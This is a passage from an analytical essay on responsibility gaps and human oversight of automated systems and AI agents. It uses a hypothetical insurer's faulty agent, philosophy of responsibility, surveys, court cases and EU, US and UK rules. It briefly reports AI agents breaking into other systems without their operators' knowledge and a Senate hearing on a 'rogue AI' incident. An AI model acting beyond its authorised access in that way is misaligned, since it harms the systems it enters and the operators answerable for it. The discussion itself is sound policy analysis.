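But an automatic limit only catches errors that somebody anticipated. Knight had a control on the prices of its orders, but it did not apply to those 212 because they had arrived before the market opened. If the insurer blocked its agent from ending more than 100 payments in an hour, the agent would still end the 40 wrong ones. When no limit catches an error, the outcome still depends on whether a person can act in time.

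That doesn't require a person to approve everything. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an agent that asks before every click defeats the purpose of delegation. They recommend that the agent pause just before a step that is hard to reverse and show its exact effect. The insurer's agent could draft its notices freely but wait for the case manager before sending any that end a patient's stay. He would have to see which patients were about to go home, because he would learn almost nothing from a request to approve "40 updates."

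The insurer can test whether anyone has time to stop its agent by planting faults in a copy of its systems, including some at night and on weekends. It measures the time from the first visible sign of each fault until someone with the authority and skill to do so has stopped the agent and reversed its actions. It then compares this with the time the same action would take to cause irreversible harm in the live system. If the response takes longer, no automatic control stops the fault, and nobody able to judge the action had a chance to refuse it beforehand, no one can step in before errors of that kind cause irreversible harm.

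## Whether anyone is responsible for a decision no one could stop

On the Tuesday when the insurer's agent treated 40 stays as finished, the centres began sending patients home at 11:00. The insurer could not have suspended the agent and called the centres before 11:25. Suppose one of those patients fell on her stairs that evening. Nobody could have stopped the decision that sent her home, but her family will still want to know who was at fault.

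### Matthias's argument

For machines that keep learning while they are in use, Matthias's answer is that it may be nobody's fault. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce his argument to three steps:

1. When a system learns and changes its own behaviour, people find it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to control or predict what it does.
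2. A person can be morally responsible for what the system does if and only if people can control and predict it well enough.
3. When they can't, no human being is responsible for what it does.

Like Sterz and colleagues, Lang and colleagues accept that responsibility requires knowledge and control. They add that ignorance or lack of control excuses a person only if it isn't her own fault.

The insurer's agent went wrong because an update had swapped the day and the month, not because of anything it had learned. But the conclusion doesn't depend on why people lack knowledge and control. On that Tuesday they lacked them because only the claims director, who was hard to reach, was allowed to suspend the agent. Someone at the insurer had set it up that way, so the qualification matters much more here than for a machine that surprises even a careful owner.

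Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is confident that it is benign, and he was wrong in several earlier disagreements with the system. He defers to it and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies. There was no responsibility gap in the enterprise sense, because he could have ordered the biopsy. But his mistake was reasonable, and many people would hesitate to blame him. Someone who could have stopped a decision therefore does not always deserve blame for it. The patient who fell may be the opposite case, where someone deserves blame although nobody could have stopped the decision.

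### Four kinds of gap

The word "responsible" covers several things that can go missing separately. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps in 2021:

| Gap | What is missing | After the patient's fall |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Perhaps nobody was careless enough to deserve it |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain and justify what they did | The case manager can't tell the family why payment ended |
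| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision to citizens | A problem only if the insurer was acting for the state |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Nobody at the insurer thought it was their job to watch the agent |

Filling one of these gaps can leave the others open. Once the data team has traced the fault, the insurer can give the family a full explanation, even if it has no one to blame. The insurer could also dismiss an employee who deserved it without being able to explain what the agent did. Active responsibility is the closest of the four to what a company needs to stop a decision, because it concerns what people can do before the harm occurs.

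### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

Many philosophers reply to Matthias that someone had control earlier. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, illustrate this reply with a drunk driver who may have had no control over the car when it crashed, but did have control when he decided to drink. Lang and colleagues describe the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's similar view that whoever delegated the task is responsible. On this view, if a hospital lets software draw lots for scarce treatment, its staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board.

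This works well for the case of the patient's fall if the claims director made herself the only person allowed to suspend the agent. She had the authority to write a different rule and months to think about it. She could also have foreseen that the agent, which acts within seconds, might go wrong while she was in a meeting.

She didn't need to foresee this particular fall. If the insurer decides 10,000 claims a year and 2% of the decisions are wrong, she can expect about 200 wrong decisions without knowing which patients they will affect. Under tracing, she is responsible for accepting that risk and for leaving no way to catch the errors.

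It is less clear whether she is also fully responsible for each of the 200. Mainz and colleagues think that a government that hands decisions to an AI system is at least partially responsible for what the system does. But if whoever chose the system is always fully responsible, they find it puzzling that so many people believe in responsibility gaps. That many people believe in these gaps is weak evidence that the gaps exist. Still, partial responsibility seems right, because the director decided how much risk patients would run but never decided anything about the individual patient.

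Tracing has more trouble when nobody designed the arrangement as a whole. In an invented example, three departments change the insurer's procedure over two years:

- The IT department takes the case notes off the approval screen so that it loads faster. The medical reviewer can still telephone the case manager.
- The operations manager raises the reviewer's load to 120 files a day. She no longer has time to telephone, but the case manager, by now an experienced physiotherapist, can add days herself.
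- The legal department withdraws the case manager's right to add days, because a doctor approves every stay anyway.

Each department's change, on its own, would have left someone able to stop a wrong decision, but after the third change nobody can. The legal department removed the last safeguard, but it is to blame only if it knew, or should have known, that the reviewer had neither the notes nor the time to catch a wrong decision. The other two departments could not have known what the legal department would do a year later.

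Checking every change by itself would not have revealed the problem. With *n* changes, the number of combinations of two or more is

$$2^n-n-1$$

Three changes can form 4 combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. The insurer doesn't have to examine them all if it checks the whole procedure after each change. If nobody had the job of checking, one can blame whoever should have assigned it, much as Jiang and Naumov blame a committee chair who assigns no reviewer. But this traces responsibility to a chief executive who failed to assign the check and may never have heard of any of the three changes.

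### Holding the company responsible

Holding the insurer itself responsible avoids the search for an individual. The philosopher Christian List argued in 2021 that organisations can be agents in their own right and that we can hold them responsible. According to Lang and colleagues, he also thinks we should tolerate new AI technologies only if we can fill any responsibility gaps they create. His view of organisations fits the case of the three departments well, since the insurer made all three changes even though no single employee made all three.

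Blaming the insurer instead of its software works only if a company is the kind of agent that can be responsible. Mainz and colleagues quote the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who uses "merely minimal agent" for something that can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible. His examples are autonomous weapons, computer programs and group agents. If he is right about groups, the insurer can't be responsible either. List has the better case in practice, because a company can consider a complaint, admit a mistake and change its rules, and its software can't do that on its own initiative.

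Treating the company as a single agent is much less helpful for finding out who could have intervened. By 10:30 on the Tuesday, half an hour before the first patient left, the case manager knew about the notices, the data team had traced them to the AI agent and the claims director had the right to suspend it. As a single agent, the insurer would pass the test for a gap, because it had the authority, competence and information. But nobody stopped the AI agent, because these people had not reached each other. For that test, a company counts as a body only if its members can act together in time.

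Surveys suggest that companies find it easier to name a responsible body than to build a way to stop the system. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* reports on an IBM survey of over 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, in which 98% of executives said they had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. The two surveys polled different groups and relied on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and IBM and EY both sell services in this area. EY's figures don't show how many organisations let agents decide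 without being able to halt them.

### Is there a gap, and does it matter?

Some philosophers, among them Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs, doubt that AI creates responsibility gaps. Lang and colleagues discuss one argument for this view that appeals to accepted standards. A factory may be allowed to deliver goods with a defect rate of up to 2.5%. If an AI system diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time, one could likewise say that its errors fall within a tolerable limit. On this argument, a doctor who follows a system that has become the accepted standard of care has done nothing wrong, even if a patient is harmed, so there is no blame to assign and no responsibility gap.

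This argument is convincing when people have tested the system on the kinds of patients it now serves and those patients benefit from it overall. It doesn't excuse the insurer for the fall, because no accepted standard covers an agent that misreads a date and ends 40 stays. An average error rate can also hide a serious fault. If 5% of patients live alone and the software is wrong about half of them but right about everyone else, it still meets a 2.5% limit. The insurer could call each error bad luck, even though all the errors affect patients who live alone.

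In a 2023 paper, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are responsibility gaps. As Mainz and colleagues summarise the argument, either the harm is blameless or someone is indirectly responsible for it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is what they call a control gap, where a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk morally acceptable. In that case, people should make the machine safer.

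Their advice is good for decisions made too fast for anyone to step in, but a control gap differs from an enterprise's responsibility gap. Software that is wrong once in 10,000 cases may have no control gap even if nobody can stop its decisions, and an error-prone program may have a large one even though a reviewer catches its mistakes.

If half of the insurer's 200 wrong decisions a year come from a known software fault, it should fix the fault. For the other half, the insurer still has to decide whether the harm is serious enough to justify paying for someone who can intervene, even if the average risk is acceptable.

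### When a gap could be worth having

Mainz and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap can have some value. In their main example, a government has to decide who is poor enough to receive financial aid. It can employ officials or use an AI system that is just as accurate and makes the same kinds of errors. Either way, some people don't get money they are owed. An official who makes such an error is also responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for the official. If the AI system makes the error and nobody is responsible, the applicant suffers the same loss but there is no wrongdoer.

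Being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad because it leads to things like blame, punishment and guilt. Mainz and colleagues believe that it is also bad in itself. In their example, your daughter Anna and another person, Dora, have fought and have the same injuries. One attacked and the other defended herself, but neither remembers who attacked, and nobody will ever find out. They think you should still hope, for Anna's sake, that she wasn't the attacker. If they are right, responsibility for wrongdoing makes a life go worse even when it has no consequences.

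They claim only that this is one reason in favour of a gap, which other reasons may outweigh, and they accept that governments and companies should perhaps avoid most real gaps. They also list reasons for wanting to know who is responsible for an error: to punish the right person, prevent the next error, compensate the victim and explain to her what happened.

A responsibility gap spares the official a bad conscience, but it may leave the applicant with no one who owes her an explanation or a remedy. The harm to applicants is likely to be larger than the benefit to officials, because many errors are honest mistakes that would have given the official little to feel guilty about, whereas every applicant who is wrongly refused goes without the money.

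Some of the applicant's loss is avoidable. Lang and colleagues want doctors, hospitals, programmers and software companies to voluntarily accept a share of moral responsibility for errors they are not strictly to blame for. Similarly, the insurer could tell the family what happened, apologise and pay for the treatment without first proving that an employee was at fault. This would help the family a lot, but it depends on the insurer's goodwill.

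The argument also assumes that a gap spares people the burden of responsibility. Mainz and colleagues themselves distinguish between being responsible and being held responsible by others, fairly or not. If the family blames the case manager for a decision he could not stop, he becomes a moral crumple zone. The gap has not spared him that burden, and there was still no one who could have helped the patient.

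### Whom people blame

Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes a study in which a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear which member was responsible. People assigned more responsibility to a human who had worked with an AI system than to one who had worked with another human, even when they were judging themselves. The researchers think people regard AI as too constrained to be a moral agent, and so assume that the human had the real choice.

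Accounting Today also mentions a paper that found people blame a human more for an AI system's mistakes if the system merely has a manual mode. An override button that a reviewer has no time to use may therefore bring her more blame without giving her more control. The article gives few details of either study, so it is hard to tell how far the results apply to ordinary business errors.

Staff who work with AI every day sometimes shift responsibility to it. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* describes research on companies that give an AI agent a job title. When managers reviewed documents from an "AI employee", they caught fewer mistakes and were 44% more likely to send the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves. One participant's colleagues blamed errors on an AI system named Kevin. Kropp, of the consultancy BCG, told Fortune (2026) that employees felt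 they could shift accountability to such tools, and insisted that a person has to be responsible for the process.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Outsiders who judge a serious mistake may look for a human to blame, while a manager with a stack of documents may be glad to leave the checking to someone else. A company's staff could therefore feel less responsible before a mistake and still get more of the blame afterwards.

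Business leaders don't agree on who should answer for such mistakes either. In October 2026 the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania published Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives, owners and founders. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives their answers to the question of who is responsible when an AI agent makes a serious mistake:

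| Who is responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The employee who uses the agent | About 25% |
| That employee's manager | About 25% |
| The company's risk team | About 25% |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

With this split, two respondents picked at random would name the same party only about one time in five. Some of this disagreement could reflect real differences between companies rather than confusion. In one company, the manager might approve everything an agent does, while in another, the risk team sets the agent's permissions and the manager hardly knows the agent exists. Respondents from the two companies could give different answers and both be right.

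Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says that Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, put the question to senior leaders. Their most common answer was that they had never thought about it. The report also says that 48% of the managers surveyed let AI carry out work only after a person approves it, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. So most respondents could name a human approver, but the figures don't show whether that person has the time, skill and information to refuse.

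An example that Entrepreneur takes from Bloomberg shows why the question is hard. At a large American retailer, an employee used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, the manager may have encouraged the experiment, and a risk team could have limited how many emails the system could send. All three had a chance to prevent the incident beforehand, but at about 50 messages a minute, none of them could have read each one before it went out. (The story comes from a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees.)

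### Who has to pay

The law can usually make someone pay without settling any of these disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a traveller who had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. According to Dickinson Wright, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answer. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had said. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) reports that Air Canada had to compensate the traveller.

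Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result, because they generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, goes further. It lets a program commit a company to a contract that no human reviewed, so the company is bound even if no one could have stepped in.

Criminal law is less suited to such cases because it often depends on what someone knew or intended. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright points out that this is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into other systems. That leaves a serious harm and nobody who had the required state of mind, which is close to the gap Matthias described.

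Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the responsibility gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main provisions. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing such offences. The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright noted that the United States still had no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

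In effect, the bill turns tracing into law. A prosecutor would need to show only that the developer had reason to know what its agent could do and neglected the safeguards, even if no one at the company knew about the particular break-in. But the bill covers only hacking, so the patient's family could not use it against the insurer.

The senators' approach doesn't assume that people can watch what agents do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports on a Senate hearing the day before the announcement. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents do so much so quickly that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Hawley wanted the companies to pay for the harm, as manufacturers of other faulty products do.

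### Why paying afterwards doesn't give anyone the power to intervene

Compensation can still prevent harm. MeriTalk quotes Hawley as saying that liability would give AI companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". How strong the incentive is depends on how many people who suffer harm get paid. Suppose a company considers employing someone who can stop wrong decisions, at a cost of *k* per file. If only money matters, it will do so when

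$$f\,p\,q\,D>k$$

Here *p* is the chance that a decision is wrong and does harm, *f* is the share of those harms the new employee would prevent, *q* is the share of harmed people who are compensated, and *D* is the amount each of them receives.

In a hypothetical case, 2% of decisions do $20,000 of harm each, the new employee would prevent half of that harm, and it costs $50 to have her check a file. She would prevent an average of $200 of harm per file, four times the cost of checking it. But if only 5% of harmed patients obtain full compensation, she saves the company only $10 per file in payouts. The company does better financially by letting the errors through and compensating the few patients who claim. It would break even on her only if a quarter of all harmed patients obtained full compensation.

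Companies also care about their reputation, and some want to treat patients well regardless of cost. A court can also award damages greater than the harm, which raises *D*. But even a company with a strong incentive may spend its money on better software, insurance or good lawyers, which can reduce what it expects to pay without giving any employee the right and the knowledge to stop a decision.

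If the insurer pays the patient who fell and then lets the case manager suspend the agent without the claims director's approval, the claim will have helped the next patient. The change would come too late for the patient who fell, because on the Tuesday the case manager was still waiting for the director to answer her phone.

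## Laws that require someone able to overrule the system

The law may require the insurer to have someone who can overrule its software. Several laws require companies to ensure that a person can change or stop an automated system's decisions, and regulators have specified some of what that person must know and be allowed to do.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
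| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22, with regulators' guidance | To change the decision | To change the decision | All the relevant data | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To override the output or stop the system | Competence and training | The system's limits and how to read its output | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California privacy rules | To make or change the decision | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | The output and anything else relevant | Companies must comply by January 2027 |
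| US guidance on banks' models | Standing and influence to get the model changed | Expertise | How the model works and performs | Not enforceable |
| EU rules on trading algorithms | To cancel orders and challenge traders | Knowledge of the algorithms | Alerts within five seconds | Have applied since 2018 |
| UK senior managers regime | Responsibility for an area of the business | Fitness for the role | Nothing specific to single decisions | In force since 2016 |

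The GDPR, the AI Act and the California rules deal with decisions about individual people, while the US banking guidance deals with a model as a whole. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and still have nobody who can overrule the model's decision about a particular customer.

### Europe's limit on decisions without people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the article remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR.

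Under European regulators' guidance, last revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on everything. The regulators count human involvement only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. They add that this person should consider all the relevant data.

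Under this standard, an EU insurer could not rely on the medical reviewer's approval in the original example, because her screen left out most of the relevant data. A regulator would probably treat the 14 days as the software's decision.

The insurer could then look for an exception, but a contract would not be enough because the projection uses health data. The insurer would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If it relied on her consent, it would have to let her ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

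These rights help only if someone acts on them in time. The GDPR gives companies a month to respond to such a request, and longer for complicated ones. The patient's intervention window lasted from day 9 to day 14, so the insurer could meet the legal deadline and still answer her after she had gone home. Contesting the decision doesn't halt it in the meantime.

### Uber's fraud team

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether the ride-hailing company Uber had met this standard. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software had used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of a risk team had then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to examine other facts before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

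The team formally had the authority to clear a driver and had access to more than the software's output. But the court found that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by solely automated means, because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the result or shown that they had contacted these drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no example of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court considered the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". A lower court had reached the opposite conclusion.

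Uber lost because it could not show that its risk team's work made a difference. The court did not find that the team lacked authority or skill, so a company with excellent reviewers could lose the same way if it kept no record of what they looked at and when they changed a result.

Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, however, and the court accepted this as sufficient evidence of real human intervention. That seems generous, because an interview shows that the driver had a chance to explain but not that the interviewer could have kept the account open.

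Drivers had also asked for an explanation of the algorithms, and the court held that the GDPR gives them this right only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and points out that Austria's regulator granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to tell the driver which factors counted against him, even though he may be the only person who can tell the reviewer that one of them is wrong.

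Where the right did apply, the court rejected Uber's argument that its method was a trade secret. Metikoš explains that Uber could have protected its secrets by disclosing part of the information rather than none. The company had to tell drivers which factors it considered and their general weight, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

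A newer collective claim tests Article 22 on decisions that Uber makes far more often. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch foundation alleges that Uber breaks the law by letting software choose which driver gets each ride and set the pay, without human intervention. If the foundation is right, adding reviewers would be a poor remedy, because a passenger who wants a taxi now can't wait for a reviewer in Kraków to examine the offer.

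### What the EU AI Act will add

The AI Act divides oversight between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

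These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Together, the two articles cover authority, competence and information better than the GDPR does. A deployer can't comply by appointing someone senior who doesn't understand the system, or an expert who isn't allowed to overrule it. The articles are weaker on attention. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but someone who is aware of a bias can still be swayed by it. In one randomised trial, a language model misled physicians who had received training in the use of AI.

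When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. As in the insurer's approval chain, each person can prevent the action but can't ensure that it happens. This trade-off is sensible if the main danger is wrongly stopping an innocent person.

### California's two approaches

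California's privacy rules let companies avoid most duties for automated decisions by involving a person. That person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Companies that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

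This definition is close to the test for a responsibility gap because it requires a single person to have all three elements. That person must also carry out the analysis, so a company can't comply by making the patient's notes available to a reviewer who never opens them. The definition doesn't specify how long the analysis should take.

California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, at the end of August 2026. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the bill bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person has to review the decision, and the worker is entitled to notice and access to data. The reviewer would have to "corroborate the decision", according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *The California tech bills passed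 in session's final hours* (2026).

The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, but Governor Gavin Newsom could still veto it. HR Dive reports that in 2025 he vetoed an earlier version that also covered hiring and promotion. He shared the concern behind it but objected that it required notices even for "the most innocuous tools" and did not directly address misuse. California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) gives 30 September as his deadline for signing or vetoing the new bill, and says that bills he signs would usually take effect on 1 January 2027.

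A requirement to "corroborate" a system's recommendation could let mistakes through. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker for low output. A manager can corroborate the recommendation by checking that his output was low, without asking whether the conveyor belt beside him had been broken all month. To catch the mistake, she would also have to look for reasons to reject the recommendation.

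### Effective challenge at US banks

In 2011, American bank regulators published guidance on model risk that relied on "effective challenge", meaning that people other than a model's developers examine it critically and can get it changed. The guidance said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

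The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea but changes the wording. Challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The competence and influence requirements are largely unchanged, but independence replaces incentives. This may weaken the challenge, because an independent reviewer has no reason to protect the model but may also have no reason to search hard for its faults. The guidance still mentions misaligned incentives, as a possible conflict of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

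Challengers look for faults in the model rather than in individual lending decisions. The guidance encourages managers to question a model's assumptions when its results surprise them, and banks to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. If a challenger heard from the two branch managers who thought their bank's software misjudged customers with unusual bankruptcies, the bank might correct the model for future customers. The customers it had already refused would still have no loan.

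The guidance also says that a bank should understand the design of any model it buys from a provider, validate the model and monitor its results, even though the bank may never see the code or data behind it. This is more demanding than trusting the provider's assurance, but a bank that can't look inside a model can check the model's results only if it has enough cases.

But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by one of the three regulators, confirms that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. It therefore doesn't cover the agents most likely to act before anyone can step in, and it wouldn't cover a fixed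 matching rule like Cigna's. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

### A stop button for trading algorithms

Under EU rules, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, a capability known in the rules as "kill functionality". It must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order.

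Knight Capital had none of this in working order. At its average rate of loss, a five-second delay would have cost the firm about $850,000, less than 0.2% of what it lost in 45 minutes. Even a perfect stop button only limits the damage, because cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades.

The rules also require risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of the algorithms, the skill to follow up alerts, and the authority to challenge traders. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. At the insurer, where it took 45 minutes to reach the claims director, such a requirement would have removed most of the delay.

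This approach suits trading partly because stopping is usually safe. A firm that stops trading for ten minutes may lose some profit, whereas a hospital or payment service that switches off its software may harm the people who depend on it. Growing losses are also a clear warning sign for a trading firm. An insurer that sends patients home too early saves money, so there would be no such warning in its accounts.

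### Named managers in the UK

The UK's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, holds individual managers responsible for areas of the business. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can act against her, but only if they show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

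This resembles the philosophers' idea of tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. The regime would help most in cases like the three departments whose separate changes left nobody able to correct a wrong projection. A single manager responsible for claims as a whole would have had a strong personal reason to check the procedure after each change.

The regime gives the named person no power to help a particular patient. She may oversee a million claims a year and learn about a fault from a quarterly report. The regime can also create a false sense of safety if a firm takes the name on the statement as proof that someone is in control. Its main strength is that the named person, unlike the people blamed in a moral crumple zone, usually has enough authority to pay for more reviewers or give the case manager a stop button.

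### Do these laws expect too much of people?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His main objection is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They have trouble judging when an algorithm is wrong, sometimes follow it when they shouldn't, and sometimes override it when it is right. He argues that such policies are worse than useless, because officials can cite human oversight to justify an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable. When the algorithm fails, the blame tends to fall on the person overseeing it rather than on the people who chose it.

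Much of the evidence on reviewers, such as the recruiters' results and the batches of refusals at Cigna, supports him. But people are worse at some kinds of oversight than others, and the Cigna medical director who read her files did catch errors. Whether a reviewer adds anything depends on the task, the errors and the time available, so a law can't settle the question by assuming an answer.

One reply is that lawmakers can require companies to prove that their oversight works. Green himself proposes a similar rule for government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm. A private company has no electorate to consult, but a regulator could ask it for the same evidence.

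The rate at which reviewers overrule a system is poor proof that they catch its errors, though companies might offer it as such. A rate of 1% could mean that the system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in ten. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking.

Counting how many planted errors the reviewers catch gives better proof, but a regulator should also check the size of the test. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. A small firm may not handle enough cases for a test that large, and a firm that chooses its own errors can choose easy ones. Regulators could supply the test cases, as they do in some other fields.

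Even so, this seems a better answer to Green than dropping human oversight. The Uber ruling already partly does this by requiring the company to show that its staff had a real influence. It falls short of what Green wants because Uber could have met that requirement by showing that its reviewers sometimes changed decisions, without showing that the changes were improvements.

### Gaps that can survive compliance

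None of the rules in the table limits how many decisions a reviewer may handle. A regulator could read such a limit into the AI Act's requirement of "necessary support", or into the GDPR guidance, since nobody can consider all the relevant data without time to read it. But a company filling in a form about its reviewer's rights and qualifications could easily describe her as fit for the job whether she gets 24 files a day or 120.

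Large volumes can make it easier to justify having no reviewer. European regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for a job may need fully automated software to draw up a shortlist, under the exception for contracts. This is practical, because the employer might otherwise read none of the applications properly. But it means that applicants for the jobs that attract the most applications may have the least chance of someone noticing an error before the job goes to somebody else.

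Divided approvals are harder to regulate with such laws. Suppose a nurse replaces the AI system at the first step of the insurer's approval chain. She and the medical reviewer are both well qualified and consider all the data, so neither step looks automated. If the nurse wrongly refuses approval, this leaves the same responsibility gap as if the AI system had done so, even though nobody broke a rule about human review.

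In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The two companies therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by each claiming that the other decided.

The rules mostly concern the official reviewer, but the person who notices the error may be a case manager, a bank clerk or a nurse. Only the trading rules require the company to maintain direct contact between the staff who monitor the system and those who can stop it. Under the other rules, an employee who correctly identifies a mistake may have no legal route to anyone authorized to correct it.

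Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from the decision to delegate. A company that lets an agent act without prior review would have to define the agent's powers in advance, and companies that share a task would have to agree beforehand on who is responsible for what. They call oversight meaningful only if the responsible party has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm.

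Their definition improves on most existing rules by including time, but it leaves out competence. Even with all three, the insurer's first case manager, who had no medical training, couldn't have judged how many days the patient needed.

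## How to find and close a gap in a single decision

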